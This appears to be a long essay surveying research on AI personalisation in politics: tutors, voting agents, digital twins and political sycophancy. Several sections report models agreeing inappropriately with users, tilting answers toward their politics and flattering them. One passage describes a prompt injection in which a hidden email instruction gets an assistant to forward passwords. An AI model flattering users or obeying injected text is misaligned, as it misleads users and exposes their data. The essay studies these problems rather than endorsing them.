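A tutor can adapt to a pupil's level by changing the difficulty, the order of topics and the amount of help in response to her answers. It can also adapt to her interests by changing the examples, so that a football fan learns probability from penalty kicks. Either way, it teaches the same material, and a test can show whether the adaptation worked.

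Adapting to a pupil's beliefs can change what the pupil learns. In a lesson on rent control, a younger pupil might need a simpler graph, and a music fan might follow the economics better through capped ticket prices. But if the tutor left out the evidence on new building for a pupil whose parents rent, and the evidence on evictions for one whose parents own flats, two children in the same class would learn different facts. A tutor may still need to know what a pupil believes so that it can find and correct misconceptions and choose the objection the pupil most needs to hear.

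The evidence for adapting teaching material to students' interests is encouraging. *Learning in Context* (2025) presents PAGE, a system that rewrites material to fit each student's main subject and personal interests. In a tutoring system used for a semester, students given the adapted material learned more, found it more relevant and engaging, and trusted it more. Greater trust is welcome in a statistics course, but it would also make a slanted history tutor more effective at swaying students.

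*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* found that general access to AI may have lasting benefits as well. In a second session, after the learning phase, the students who had used AI wrote essays that scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Their use of evidence and examples improved more clearly, by 0.35 standard deviations.

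### Whose values a tutor should follow

At least four parties have some claim to set an AI tutor's values on a contested subject. The pupil has a claim because it is her mind, and an older pupil's convictions deserve respect. But she is there partly to meet ideas she doesn't hold. Parents have authority over their children's upbringing, but a tutor that followed each family's politics would undo one of the main benefits of a shared classroom. The school answers to the public for what it teaches. The tutor's maker has the weakest claim, since no parent or voter chose it, but it has the most practical influence because its training determines what the tutor does without instructions.

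Rules for human teachers already settle part of this in favour of the school, within limits. In England, the Education Act 1996 forbids state schools to promote partisan political views in teaching and requires them to present opposing views to pupils in a balanced way. German civic education follows the Beutelsbach Consensus of 1976, which says that teachers must not overwhelm pupils with an opinion and must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics. A school could reasonably hold an AI tutor to the same standard, but it would need to know the maker's instructions to the tutor and test the tutor's answers.

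*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) shows how a chatbot might teach politics this way. In this German experiment, 331 adults used a voting-advice chatbot before the 2024 European Parliament election. Users could first ask anything about the election. They then picked parties and topics and responded to ten policy statements, and after each response the chatbot explained how the parties' positions compared with the user's. At the end it ranked the parties by how closely they agreed with the user, but the user's opinions were not supposed to change what it said about each party.

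Participants liked the simple language, and those with less education were more likely to feel informed. The chatbot encouraged both reflection and rationalisation, but didn't necessarily change anyone's opinion. Many participants didn't trust it because it didn't disclose its sources. The study measured how informed people felt, not what they had learned. Of the participants, 88% had already used Germany's official voting-advice website. Only 39% completed all ten statements, and the completion rate might well be lower in a class of fifteen-year-olds.

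### Agents that negotiate, filter and vote

An AI agent that speaks for someone acts in her name. A tenant's agent could negotiate next year's rent with the landlord's agent, perhaps accepting a longer lease in return for a smaller increase. It could also filter scams out of her messages before she reads them, or even vote on her behalf.

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes the last of these for everyone. Each citizen would have an agent trained to reflect their opinions, ethical intuitions and priorities for public spending, and the agents would read every bill and vote on it. Lavi argues that direct democracy has always failed because nobody has time to study all the legislation, and that voting for a representative every few years is a poor substitute. An agent would have the time, so a tenant who works two jobs would have as much say over a zoning amendment as a retired lawyer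 who reads the drafts.

Early attempts to predict people's votes show some promise. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) fine-tuned six models to predict citizens' choices between policies. The models were more accurate than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people simply support the proposals of the candidate on their side of politics. They also improved estimates of what the whole population wanted when researchers had answers from only a sample. Using models for these estimates is safer than having an agent vote for one person, because errors about different people can cancel out.

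### Gwern's "Guardian Angels"

The writer Gwern Branwen makes the most ambitious case for such agents in *Guardian Angels* (2026). A guardian angel is a model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences, in place of the helpful assistant that companies now offer everyone. This person, whom Gwern calls the principal, decides what is worth doing, and copies of the model do the work.

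One of Gwern's reasons is that chatbots serve their owners' interests rather than their users'. The owners make money from subscriptions and advertising, and would make more by replacing workers than by helping them. Gwern also wants a model good enough to make a writer a hundred times more productive, but finds that chatbots forget every correction and imitate Gwern's writing badly, despite the millions of words Gwern has published.

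The third reason is security. The essay gives the example of Gwern's great-aunt, who gets so many phone scams that her daughter screens all her calls. Gwern expects AI to put everyone in her position soon. General assistants are also easy to trick because they follow instructions in almost any text they read. If an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, an assistant may obey it. Gwern speculates that a model with the tenant's own goals would be much harder to fool, because it would have no more reason than she does to send her passwords to a stranger.

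The method trains a model on everything the principal has written, whereas today's assistants use stored profiles and memories. Training continues for as long as she uses the model, with each new message or correction adjusting the weights slightly, a technique called dynamic evaluation. Mixing in some older general text prevents the model from losing its other abilities. To find gaps in the model's knowledge, the system runs several versions of it, asks the principal about decisions on which their outputs differ, and trains on her answers. She might get many questions in the first weeks and later only a few hard ones a day.

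In politics, the guardian angel would vote and take part in consultations on its own, asking the person it represents only when uncertain. Gwern argues that ordinary chatbots can't fill this role because users will rightly expect the chatbots' own political leanings to covertly influence what they do.

This is part of a wider argument for agents that the user controls. An agent that belongs to a platform can have a conflict of interest. If a property website earns its fees from landlords and also supplies a tenant's negotiating agent, the tenant can't know whether the agent bargained as hard as it could. Under Gwern's principle of "mental sovereignty", a guardian angel must not steer its principal in any way that doesn't come from her. Gwern's essay also proposes dedicated servers with encrypted connections, because American law gives people little privacy in data they hand to a company.

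Gwern has founded a company to build guardian angels and was still exploring a first prototype in summer 2026, so these are plans by someone with a stake in them. The essay suggests designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month at first, so the landlord would have a guardian angel years before the tenant did. An agent that is completely loyal to its user may also be worse for everybody else, since it would help a dishonest user as readily as an honest one. All the benefits also depend on the model correctly predicting what its user thinks.

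### How well a digital twin predicts its person

Researchers test this with digital twins, models set up to answer as one real person would. The best-known study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), which they have since updated. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played games with real money, then repeated these tests two weeks later.

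The first version became famous for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the twins were 85% as accurate at matching people's answers as the people themselves were two weeks later, not that the twins got 85% of the answers right.

The updated study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports plain accuracy, which is easier to interpret. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, twins given both the interview and other survey answers got 72.8% right. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, and always guessing the most common answer scored 59.3%. The interview and survey answers therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between those two benchmarks. Twins given only demographic facts such as age, race and politics scored only 60.4%. Much shorter interviews would do nearly as well as full ones. When a random 80%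 of the transcript was removed, accuracy for interview-only twins fell from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Other studies report much weaker results. A dataset called Twin-2K-500 contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) puts the accuracy of twins built from it at about 72%, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects the twins had not seen. The twins' accuracy, measured by how close their answers were to the people's, was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information. Within each question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.20, and it was lower on political questions.

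Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can look accurate while capturing little about its person. Suppose that support for a rent cap averages 60 out of 100 and our tenant answers 90. A twin that answers 60 for everybody will be fairly close for most people, but it misses the 30 points that separate the tenant from the average. Ahn and colleagues removed the averages from four datasets and found that the twins explained between 2% and 11% of the variation in these personal differences. In all four, giving everyone the average answer scored better than the twins did. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same with personality questionnaires, where low average error often came from guessing how people usually score.

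Inconsistency in people's own answers explains less than half of the problem. When participants answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the variation in their personal differences was stable. Most of that stable part was specific to the question. For example, a person might support a rent cap more than most people do but care less than most about parks. The twins recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific part, and about a quarter on direct questions about support for policies.

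These results are hard to compare with the 72.8% because the models, questions and measures all differ. I think the most important difference is how closely the questions match the information the twin was given. Park's survey covered politics, religion and family, as did the interviews and the other survey answers, whereas Peng's studies covered new topics. A ballot contains questions on both familiar and new topics.

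Gwern expects that a model can capture the differences between people with a fairly small amount of information, if it asks the right questions. The evidence so far is mixed. Ahn and colleagues gave a simple statistical model the full Twin-2K-500 records and let it learn from other participants' answers to each target question. It explained 15% of the variation in personal differences, about a quarter of the stable variation, so 500 general questions leave a lot out. But a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific part, while the digital twins recovered a tenth. This supports Gwern's idea of asking the principal, and counts against letting an agent infer her opinion from what else it knows about her.

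None of these studies tested continual training on one person, which is how a guardian angel would learn from its user's corrections. Ahn and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned on many people's answers recovered less of what was specific to each person than they had before fine-tuning. Park and colleagues did get a gain, to 75.2%, but they trained the model on other participants' answers to the same questions it was meant to predict.

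### Twenty ballot items

Suppose the tenant's city puts twenty measures on the ballot and her twin fills it in. If the twin had the 72.8% accuracy that Park and colleagues measured on each measure, it would make about 5.4 mistakes on average (20 × 0.272).

| Who or what fills in the ballot | Accuracy per question | Expected mismatches in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 8.1 |
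| A twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 7.9 |
| A twin with an interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 5.4 |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% | 4.1 |

If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the twin gets the whole ballot right is 0.728²⁰, or about 1 in 570. Even a twin with 95% accuracy would make one mistake per ballot on average, and would get the whole ballot right only 36% of the time.

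On a real ballot, a yes-or-no measure should be easier to predict than the many survey questions that offer more than two answers, but an obscure local bond could be harder than anything in the survey. The last row of the table shows that the twin adds only 1.3 mismatches to the four that the tenant would produce herself, which a defender of voting agents could cite. But the tenant is entitled to change her answer, and may have learned something or thought again, while the twin's added mismatches have no such justification.

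The mistakes probably wouldn't be random either. Park and colleagues found that the twins' opinions correlated more strongly with political ideology than real people's do, at 0.38 on average against 0.26. If the tenant is a liberal who opposes one popular liberal measure, her twin is most likely to get her vote wrong on that measure. Across a whole city, such agents could make the electorate look more divided along party lines than it is.

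Letting the agent ask the tenant for help would reduce the errors, but only if it can identify the measures it is unsure about. If it handed her five measures at random, it would still make about four mistakes on the other fifteen. It would make fewer if it handed her the five it was most likely to get wrong. She could also review a completed ballot with a reason beside each vote, which would take longer but leave the decision with her.

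Changing who owns the agent doesn't remove the maker's influence, because a twin that lacks information about its person falls back on the underlying model. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to those of the same model without any personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins' answers were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and more supportive of government regulation of fees, than those people's answers. In a newer study by Park and colleagues, twins with full information agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64% of the time, and showed almost no partisan lean. A user-controlled agent therefore needs detailed information about its user before it can be said to represent her.

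Negotiation may be harder than voting. Park and colleagues used money games to test how much people share, trust and cooperate, which also matters when a tenant bargains with a landlord she will keep renting from. Even with interview and survey data, the twins' predictions were no closer to people's choices than the sample's average choice was, and the twins tended to choose more like someone who only wants to maximise earnings. The tenant might accept a slightly higher rent to stay on good terms with a landlord who fixes the boiler quickly. She would do better to tell her agent about this preference and the most she is willing to pay than to let it work out her limits from her emails.

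## When the model tells its user what the user already thinks

An agent that votes or bargains for the tenant needs to reflect her views. But when she asks it a factual question, information about those views can make its answer more comfortable for her than the one her landlord would get. Researchers have found this tilt in nearly every model they have tested. It is large when the model's input states the user's politics, but it was small when researchers studied people's real ChatGPT accounts just before the 2026 midterms.

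### Preferences, experiences and claims

An assistant often has good reason to agree. In one message the tenant might say that she wants a blunt letter, that the past year has been frightening, and that rent caps never reduce new building. The letter's tone is her preference, so the assistant should follow it. Her fear is her own experience, which nobody else can check, and the assistant should acknowledge it. Her statement about rent caps is a factual claim, so the assistant should tell her what the evidence is even if she won't like it.

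In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction or resistance, and call this "inappropriate agreement". Many other tests of sycophancy count all agreement as a fault. Their grader, a language model, first sorts each claim into one of seven classes, including valid, contested and invalid, with separate classes for values and for private experience. It then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response fails if it lets stand a claim that needed challenging, even by saying nothing about it. The grader agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

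Answers to political questions are harder to grade than this suggests. Much of the argument over rent control is about values or about questions on which experts disagree, and people will disagree about how much the model should push back. If the tenant says that a city owes its residents stable homes, explaining housing supply doesn't correct her, because her claim is about values.

An answer can also lean towards a user without agreeing with anything she said. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this perspective sycophancy. A model might describe the council's proposal to one user as protection for tenants and to another as a price control. Both descriptions are true, and tailoring the framing can be helpful, as when a good teacher picks the one a pupil will follow most easily. It becomes a problem when each user sees only one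 description and takes it for the neutral account.

### What gives a user's politics away

A user's choice of words can reveal her politics before she has stated any view. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious subjects in the US, the UK and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions about the same policy in different words, such as "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction of the wording's political slant.

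The seven models whose weights are public switched sides altogether in 16.9% of pairs, and the three commercial models did so in 4.2%. Among the commercial models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in fewer than 1%.

Assumptions in the question moved the answers further, by 1.14 points. For example, a question about immigration might start with pressure on public services or with immigrants' contribution to economic growth. Some of this shift occurs because the answers stay relevant to the question, since an answer to a question about pressure on services should discuss them.

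Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also kept the question fixed and put a short biography of the user before it. When the biography called the user liberal or conservative, all eight models with enough usable answers moved towards that side. The gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. Race, gender, age and education made little difference. An assistant might therefore answer the tenant's question about rent control differently if she writes "as a progressive", but her age probably won't affect the answer.

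A model can also guess a user's opinion from the group she belongs to. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such guesses from reactions to what a user says. They wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both sides. In one of them, stricter air-quality rules led to 22% more investment in renewable energy and 12% higher compliance costs for manufacturers. They asked models to comment on each item. Some prompts included a user's opinion, and others only described the user as one of nine political types from the Pew Research Center, such as "Committed Conservatives". Other language models scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

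All 13 models moved towards the politics the label implied, even though the user had said nothing about the issue. Most also moved towards a stated opinion, but the models that reacted most to labels tended to react least to opinions. Kimi-K2.5's comments for right-wing and left-wing types of user were up to 15.8 points apart, yet it moved away from opinions users stated. Llama 3.3's gap was only 4.6 points for labels but 10.3 for opinions. A test using only stated opinions would therefore have rated Kimi-K2.5 as hard to sway.

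The two signals conflict for a conservative tenant who supports the cap. When a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning policy, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost seven points to the right, towards the label and away from what the user had just said. Such an answer wouldn't flatter the tenant, because it would suit a typical conservative, whose view of the cap she doesn't share.

Readers may also find it harder to notice a tilt that comes from a label than one that comes from a stated opinion, because fewer of the comments are openly one-sided. The share of comments that treated one position as the only defensible one was 18% when the models had no information about the user, 30% with a label and 38% with a stated opinion. The share that left out one side's facts was 9%, 20% and 28%, respectively. Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their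 own. The persona changed a model's starting position but hardly changed how far a user could move it.

### Memory profiles and long chats

Most people don't tell a chatbot their political type, so a memory system has to infer it from weaker evidence. Jain and colleagues gave 38 US students a chatbot to use for whatever they liked over two weeks, and each student sent it 90 queries on average. The researchers then had two models explain policies on ten subjects, such as taxes and abortion, with and without each student's chat history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views.

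Adding the history made no significant difference overall. The match improved by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer the student's politics correctly. GPT-4.1 Mini described the student's politics reasonably accurately in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. Both models abstained from guessing a student's politics far more often than personality, probably because the chats revealed less about politics.

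Personal advice changed much more. Jain and colleagues adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases in which the forum had decided they had. Without any context, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Adding the raw chat history raised that share by 12 percentage points, and adding a memory profile distilled from the same chats raised it by 45. For Claude Sonnet 4 the increases were 2 and 33 points, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of its effect.

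Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested profiles on a larger scale, with 14 models and 3,298 messages. They wrote each message as if it came from a particular invented person, and designed it to draw unwarranted agreement from the model. When a one-paragraph profile of that person came directly before the message, unwarranted agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else had almost no effect.

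The effect faded when other text followed the profile. After 32,000 tokens of science, maths and coding questions, inappropriate agreement was only 2.42 points higher than with no added context. If real products behave the same way, a memory summary would matter most at the start of a conversation. Long personal chats also raised agreement by about two points without any profile, even when the chats were another person's. This suggests that a sociable conversation makes a model somewhat more agreeable whoever the user is.

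The way the user wrote mattered more than the profile. Models without a profile agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when a message signalled that the user didn't want disagreement, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to disagreement. The tenant might therefore get a franker answer by asking "what am I missing?" than by switching off memory. The test used invented people and deliberately difficult messages, mostly outside politics, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in everyday use.

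### Training that rewards pleasing answers

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that models learn it from raters who like agreement. This fits what Kirk and colleagues found with their two fine-tuned models, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three well-known collections of ratings.

In Anthropic's collection, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. In all three, the most common result was two equally agreeable answers. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right.

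There were exceptions. When Chatbot Arena users made a moral claim that the grader judged invalid, they preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim in Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. A company could therefore reduce the problem by choosing its raters and instructions carefully. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these ratings, and training could turn a weak preference among raters into a stronger tendency in the model.

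A company can also use a language model to rate answers, and the model's marking guide can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write guides for 20 desirable qualities, including supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

They then trained a small Llama model on each guide. The model wrote several answers to a prompt, a judge scored them against the guide, and training made the above-average answers more likely. After 1,000 steps, these models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on guides for the opposite qualities. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked qualities that were likely to produce one. Twenty qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions.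 But the gap grew from 1.66 points at step 500 to 2.95 at step 1,000, and it was still widening when training stopped.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. People noticed the flattery because it was blatant, but a slight political tilt is harder to notice because a user would have to compare the answer with the one she'd have got without it.

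### What happened in 160 real accounts

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy made that comparison between 31 October and 3 November 2026. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races, and asked them about their politics without passing the answers to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent ChatGPT questions from their own accounts about the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote, such as whom to choose in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most.

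The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even when the memory setting stays the same. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which had used memory. The researchers took the average gap between answers with and without memory and subtracted the gap between answers in the same setting. If the first gap were 0.6 points and the second 0.5, for example, memory would account for 0.1.

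That is roughly what they found. Memory changed the slant of an answer by 0.12 standard deviations more than normal variation did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and the change was largest for news questions. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. That is about a twelfth of a point, as if one answer in twelve had moved by a full point and the rest had stayed the same. Both effects are below 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a "small" effect in psychology.

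A shift towards the user's party doesn't always make an answer more partisan. The researchers give the example of a Republican in Ohio who cared most about the price of prescription drugs. With memory off, the voting advice scored −1.5, which favours the Democrats. With memory on it scored 0, so the shift made it more balanced. In another example, a Democrat in Michigan cared most about protecting democracy. That user's answer scored 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate.

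The Michigan answer was unusual, as only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers recommended a candidate outright. Both came with memory on, but if memory made no difference, that would still happen by chance a quarter of the time. The Center for Information Technology Policy found that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. It found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and concluded that the tilt seems to come from what the answers emphasise.

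Emphasis may matter more than recommendations, because it can affect everyone who asks, and a user who sees only her own answer can't tell what someone else's answer put first. If ChatGPT told a tenant to vote for a particular candidate, she could easily notice and ignore the advice. But if she asked about a rent cap and her answer began with evictions, while her landlord's began with new construction, both answers could be accurate and neither reader would have much reason to complain. Some of this tailoring is useful, since a tenant probably does want to know first how a law would affect tenants.

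These results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. They cover only one chatbot over four days. The evidence that its answers move towards the user's own party is weaker than the evidence that memory changes the answers at all. Personalisation could also have a larger effect than the audit shows, because ChatGPT can often see some personal information even with memory off. Political scientists also wrote the questions, leaving out the loaded words and assumptions that people put in their own.

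### Why simulated users find much larger shifts

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 play five kinds of voter, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. These simulated voters talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the voter's opening view in 60% to 90% of conversations, which sounds like a much larger effect than a twelfth of a point.

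| Study | Information about the user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Information Technology Policy | Memory in a real ChatGPT account | Answers moved about a twelfth of a point towards the user's party on a seven-point scale |
| Jain and colleagues | Two weeks of a student's chats | No significant change overall in how well political explanations matched the student's views |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | A biography that states the user's ideology | Answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale |
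| Fu and colleagues | A description of the user's political type | Comments for left-wing and right-wing types differed by 4.0 to 15.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10 |
| Bisbee and colleagues | A simulated partisan who argues throughout the conversation | Convergence in 60% to 90% of conversations |

The scales differ, so the table can't rank the results exactly, but the tilt tends to be larger where the political signal is stronger. A real account may contain a few political remarks among hundreds of requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets, while the biographies and labels put the user's politics next to the question. Fu and colleagues also asked the models for an opinion and told them to write for a user with that background, so a model that tailored its comment was partly following instructions.

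The simulated voters in *AI Pandering* were instructed to debate the chatbot, try to win it over, and end the conversation with one code word if they had succeeded or another if they never would. The simulated voter's own output thus determined whether the chatbot counted as having agreed, and it may have misclassified politeness as agreement. A second measure, based on how similar the two sides' messages were, suggests a weaker effect. It rose by only 0.0016 per turn on a scale where 1 means essentially the same. The ChatGPT model tested was also GPT-4o, which was already old at the time.

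The answers to factual questions are more informative. When Bisbee and colleagues asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to more than 85% of the centrist and liberal voters but to only 60% to 70% of those on the far right. The rest usually got a softer answer, such as that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to almost everyone, and its account of global warming didn't vary with the voter's politics. Its answers changed where a hedged answer could still be accurate, which again suggests that the tilt is mainly in emphasis.

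The simulations are better evidence of how far a model can shift its answers toward a user's views than of how far it usually does. But the Princeton figure is an average, and someone who argues about immigration with ChatGPT every evening may be more like a simulated voter than a typical participant in the audit.

### Whether mirroring hardens views

The studies in the table measured what chatbots wrote and didn't test whether it changed anyone's mind. An echo chamber also requires people to seek out agreement, or at least accept it, and to become more certain as a result.

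There is good evidence that people like an assistant to agree with them. In *Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly set the assistant to argue for or against, and to seem introverted or extroverted. People preferred assistants that shared their opinion and rated them as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching the user's personality had little or no benefit, and introverts rated the introverted assistant as less trustworthy and competent. A company that wants good ratings therefore has more reason to match its assistant to users' opinions than to their personalities. But the experiment had no neutral assistant, which many people might like better than one that agrees or disagrees with them.

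An assistant that agrees with its users can make them more certain even if everything it tells them is true. Suppose the tenant is 60% sure that caps help tenants overall, and there are ten equally good studies, five that should each double her odds and five that should each halve them. If she reads all ten, she will still be 60% sure. If her assistant shows her only the five favourable ones and she takes them for a fair sample, her odds rise from 1.5 to 48, making her 98% sure without her having read anything false.

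Fu and colleagues cite work, including a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues, that links conversations with AI to more extreme attitudes and greater confidence in biased views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites Batista and Griffiths (2026) for the finding that chatbots tend to validate users and reinforce their existing beliefs. A chatbot that merely agrees may have less effect on people with strong views, since someone who already rates her support at 95 out of 100 can move up only five points.

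*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares online political discussions before and after the launch of ChatGPT. It finds that political positions moved further apart while feelings towards the other side became milder. Its explanation is that replies written with a model's help tend to affirm the discussion they join, and most political discussion online is among people who already agree. But much else changed in politics over the same period, so the timing alone doesn't show that ChatGPT was responsible. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also point out that they didn't compare chatbots with social media or other personalised sources. Someone who switches from a partisan feed to a slightly agreeable chatbot might hear more from the other side.

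A chatbot can also reduce polarisation. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 played a supporter of one party and talked with participants about an issue they had chosen. In one version, its instructions were to affirm the participant's stance. In another, they were to correct the belief that people in one party all agree and those in the other are extreme, for instance by mentioning that some Democrats want stricter immigration rules. The second version reduced polarisation. If the preferences that Eder and colleagues measured also hold for everyday assistants, a company whose chatbot did this would probably get lower ratings than one whose chatbot agreed with its users.

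## How a maker's politics get into a model

When a chatbot gives a slanted answer to someone with no chat history and no stated politics, the slant must come from how the company built the model rather than from adapting to the user. In a speech on 1 December 2026, US Vice President JD Vance accused the people who build AI of pushing their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, objected that Vance seemed to exempt Elon Musk, the one owner who had been caught doing this. Both accusations assume that someone intends the slant, which is sometimes true, but a company can also produce a slanted model without making any political decision.

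### The text a model learns from

A maker first collects text, most of it from the web. Filters remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages, and few engineers would call that a political choice. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines what politics remain, using a sample of about 1.4 million documents from the training sets of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The study uses families that don't share training data, so that a skew in all three couldn't come from one common collection. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

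Well over 90% of documents were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every pretraining set, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a check against human judgements, the labelling missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones. Careful filtering changed the strength of the text's lean on some issues, but not its direction.

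Left-leaning documents were often about affordable housing, renewable energy or the rights of minorities, while right-leaning ones were often about taxation, gun laws or Christianity. A model may therefore have learned about rents largely from people who sympathise with tenants.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the training text with the models' answers. They gave each model 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each statement came in 72 versions, and they sampled 30 answers to each version. They summarised the answers and the training text as positions on eight policy issues, including social welfare and migration. On average, the positions of a model and its training text correlated at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. OLMo 3's positions already correlated at 0.92 with those in its main pretraining set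 before any post-training. Pythia's correlation was only 0.66, which could be due to chance, and many of its answers were unusable.

The correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only eight issues. The pretraining sets also correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's training text nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues don't claim that the text caused the answers. But it is the most likely cause in a base model, which has been through pretraining only, because little else has shaped its weights.

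### Example answers, raters and written rules

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and people choose it more deliberately. Only about 2.5% of OLMo 3's post-training documents had a political lean, less than half the share in pretraining. But left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 among the example answers and by 4.5 to 1 among the preference pairs. OLMo 3's makers may not have intended this imbalance, since such collections are mainly meant to teach a model to follow instructions.

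Political views can also enter a model through raters, the people who score its answers during training. They can't score every answer, so makers often train a reward model, a second program that predicts their scores, and the chatbot learns from those predictions. If a rater favours answers she agrees with, the reward model may extend her preference to questions she never saw. The maker chooses and instructs the raters, but it may never ask how they vote. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recommends recruiting raters with a wider range of political, geographic and demographic backgrounds.

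Written rules are the most deliberate choice at this stage, but they can still have unintended effects. The "social harmony" marking guide, for example, rewarded agreement with false claims. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones, including images of Nazis and of America's founders. Brookings suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias in training.

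A rule can also change how a model handles politics from one version to the next. When Brookings gave chatbots political quizzes in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 regularly picked an answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused even after several requests. Brookings infers that Anthropic had added safeguards.

### Seven models before and after post-training

If a chatbot's politics came only from pretraining text, they would be much the same as those of the base model it was built from. Bladon and Bent (2026) tested this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* by comparing attitudes to countries in the base and chat versions of seven small models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones.

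In Bladon and Bent's test, a model reads about a dispute between two countries. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. One side calls the flight a navigation error and the other calls it deliberate. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably, and then which acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names. They kept the 31 scenarios in which the model usually chose a different country for each question, as it would if it really preferred one. They measured the probability the model gave to each answer letter.

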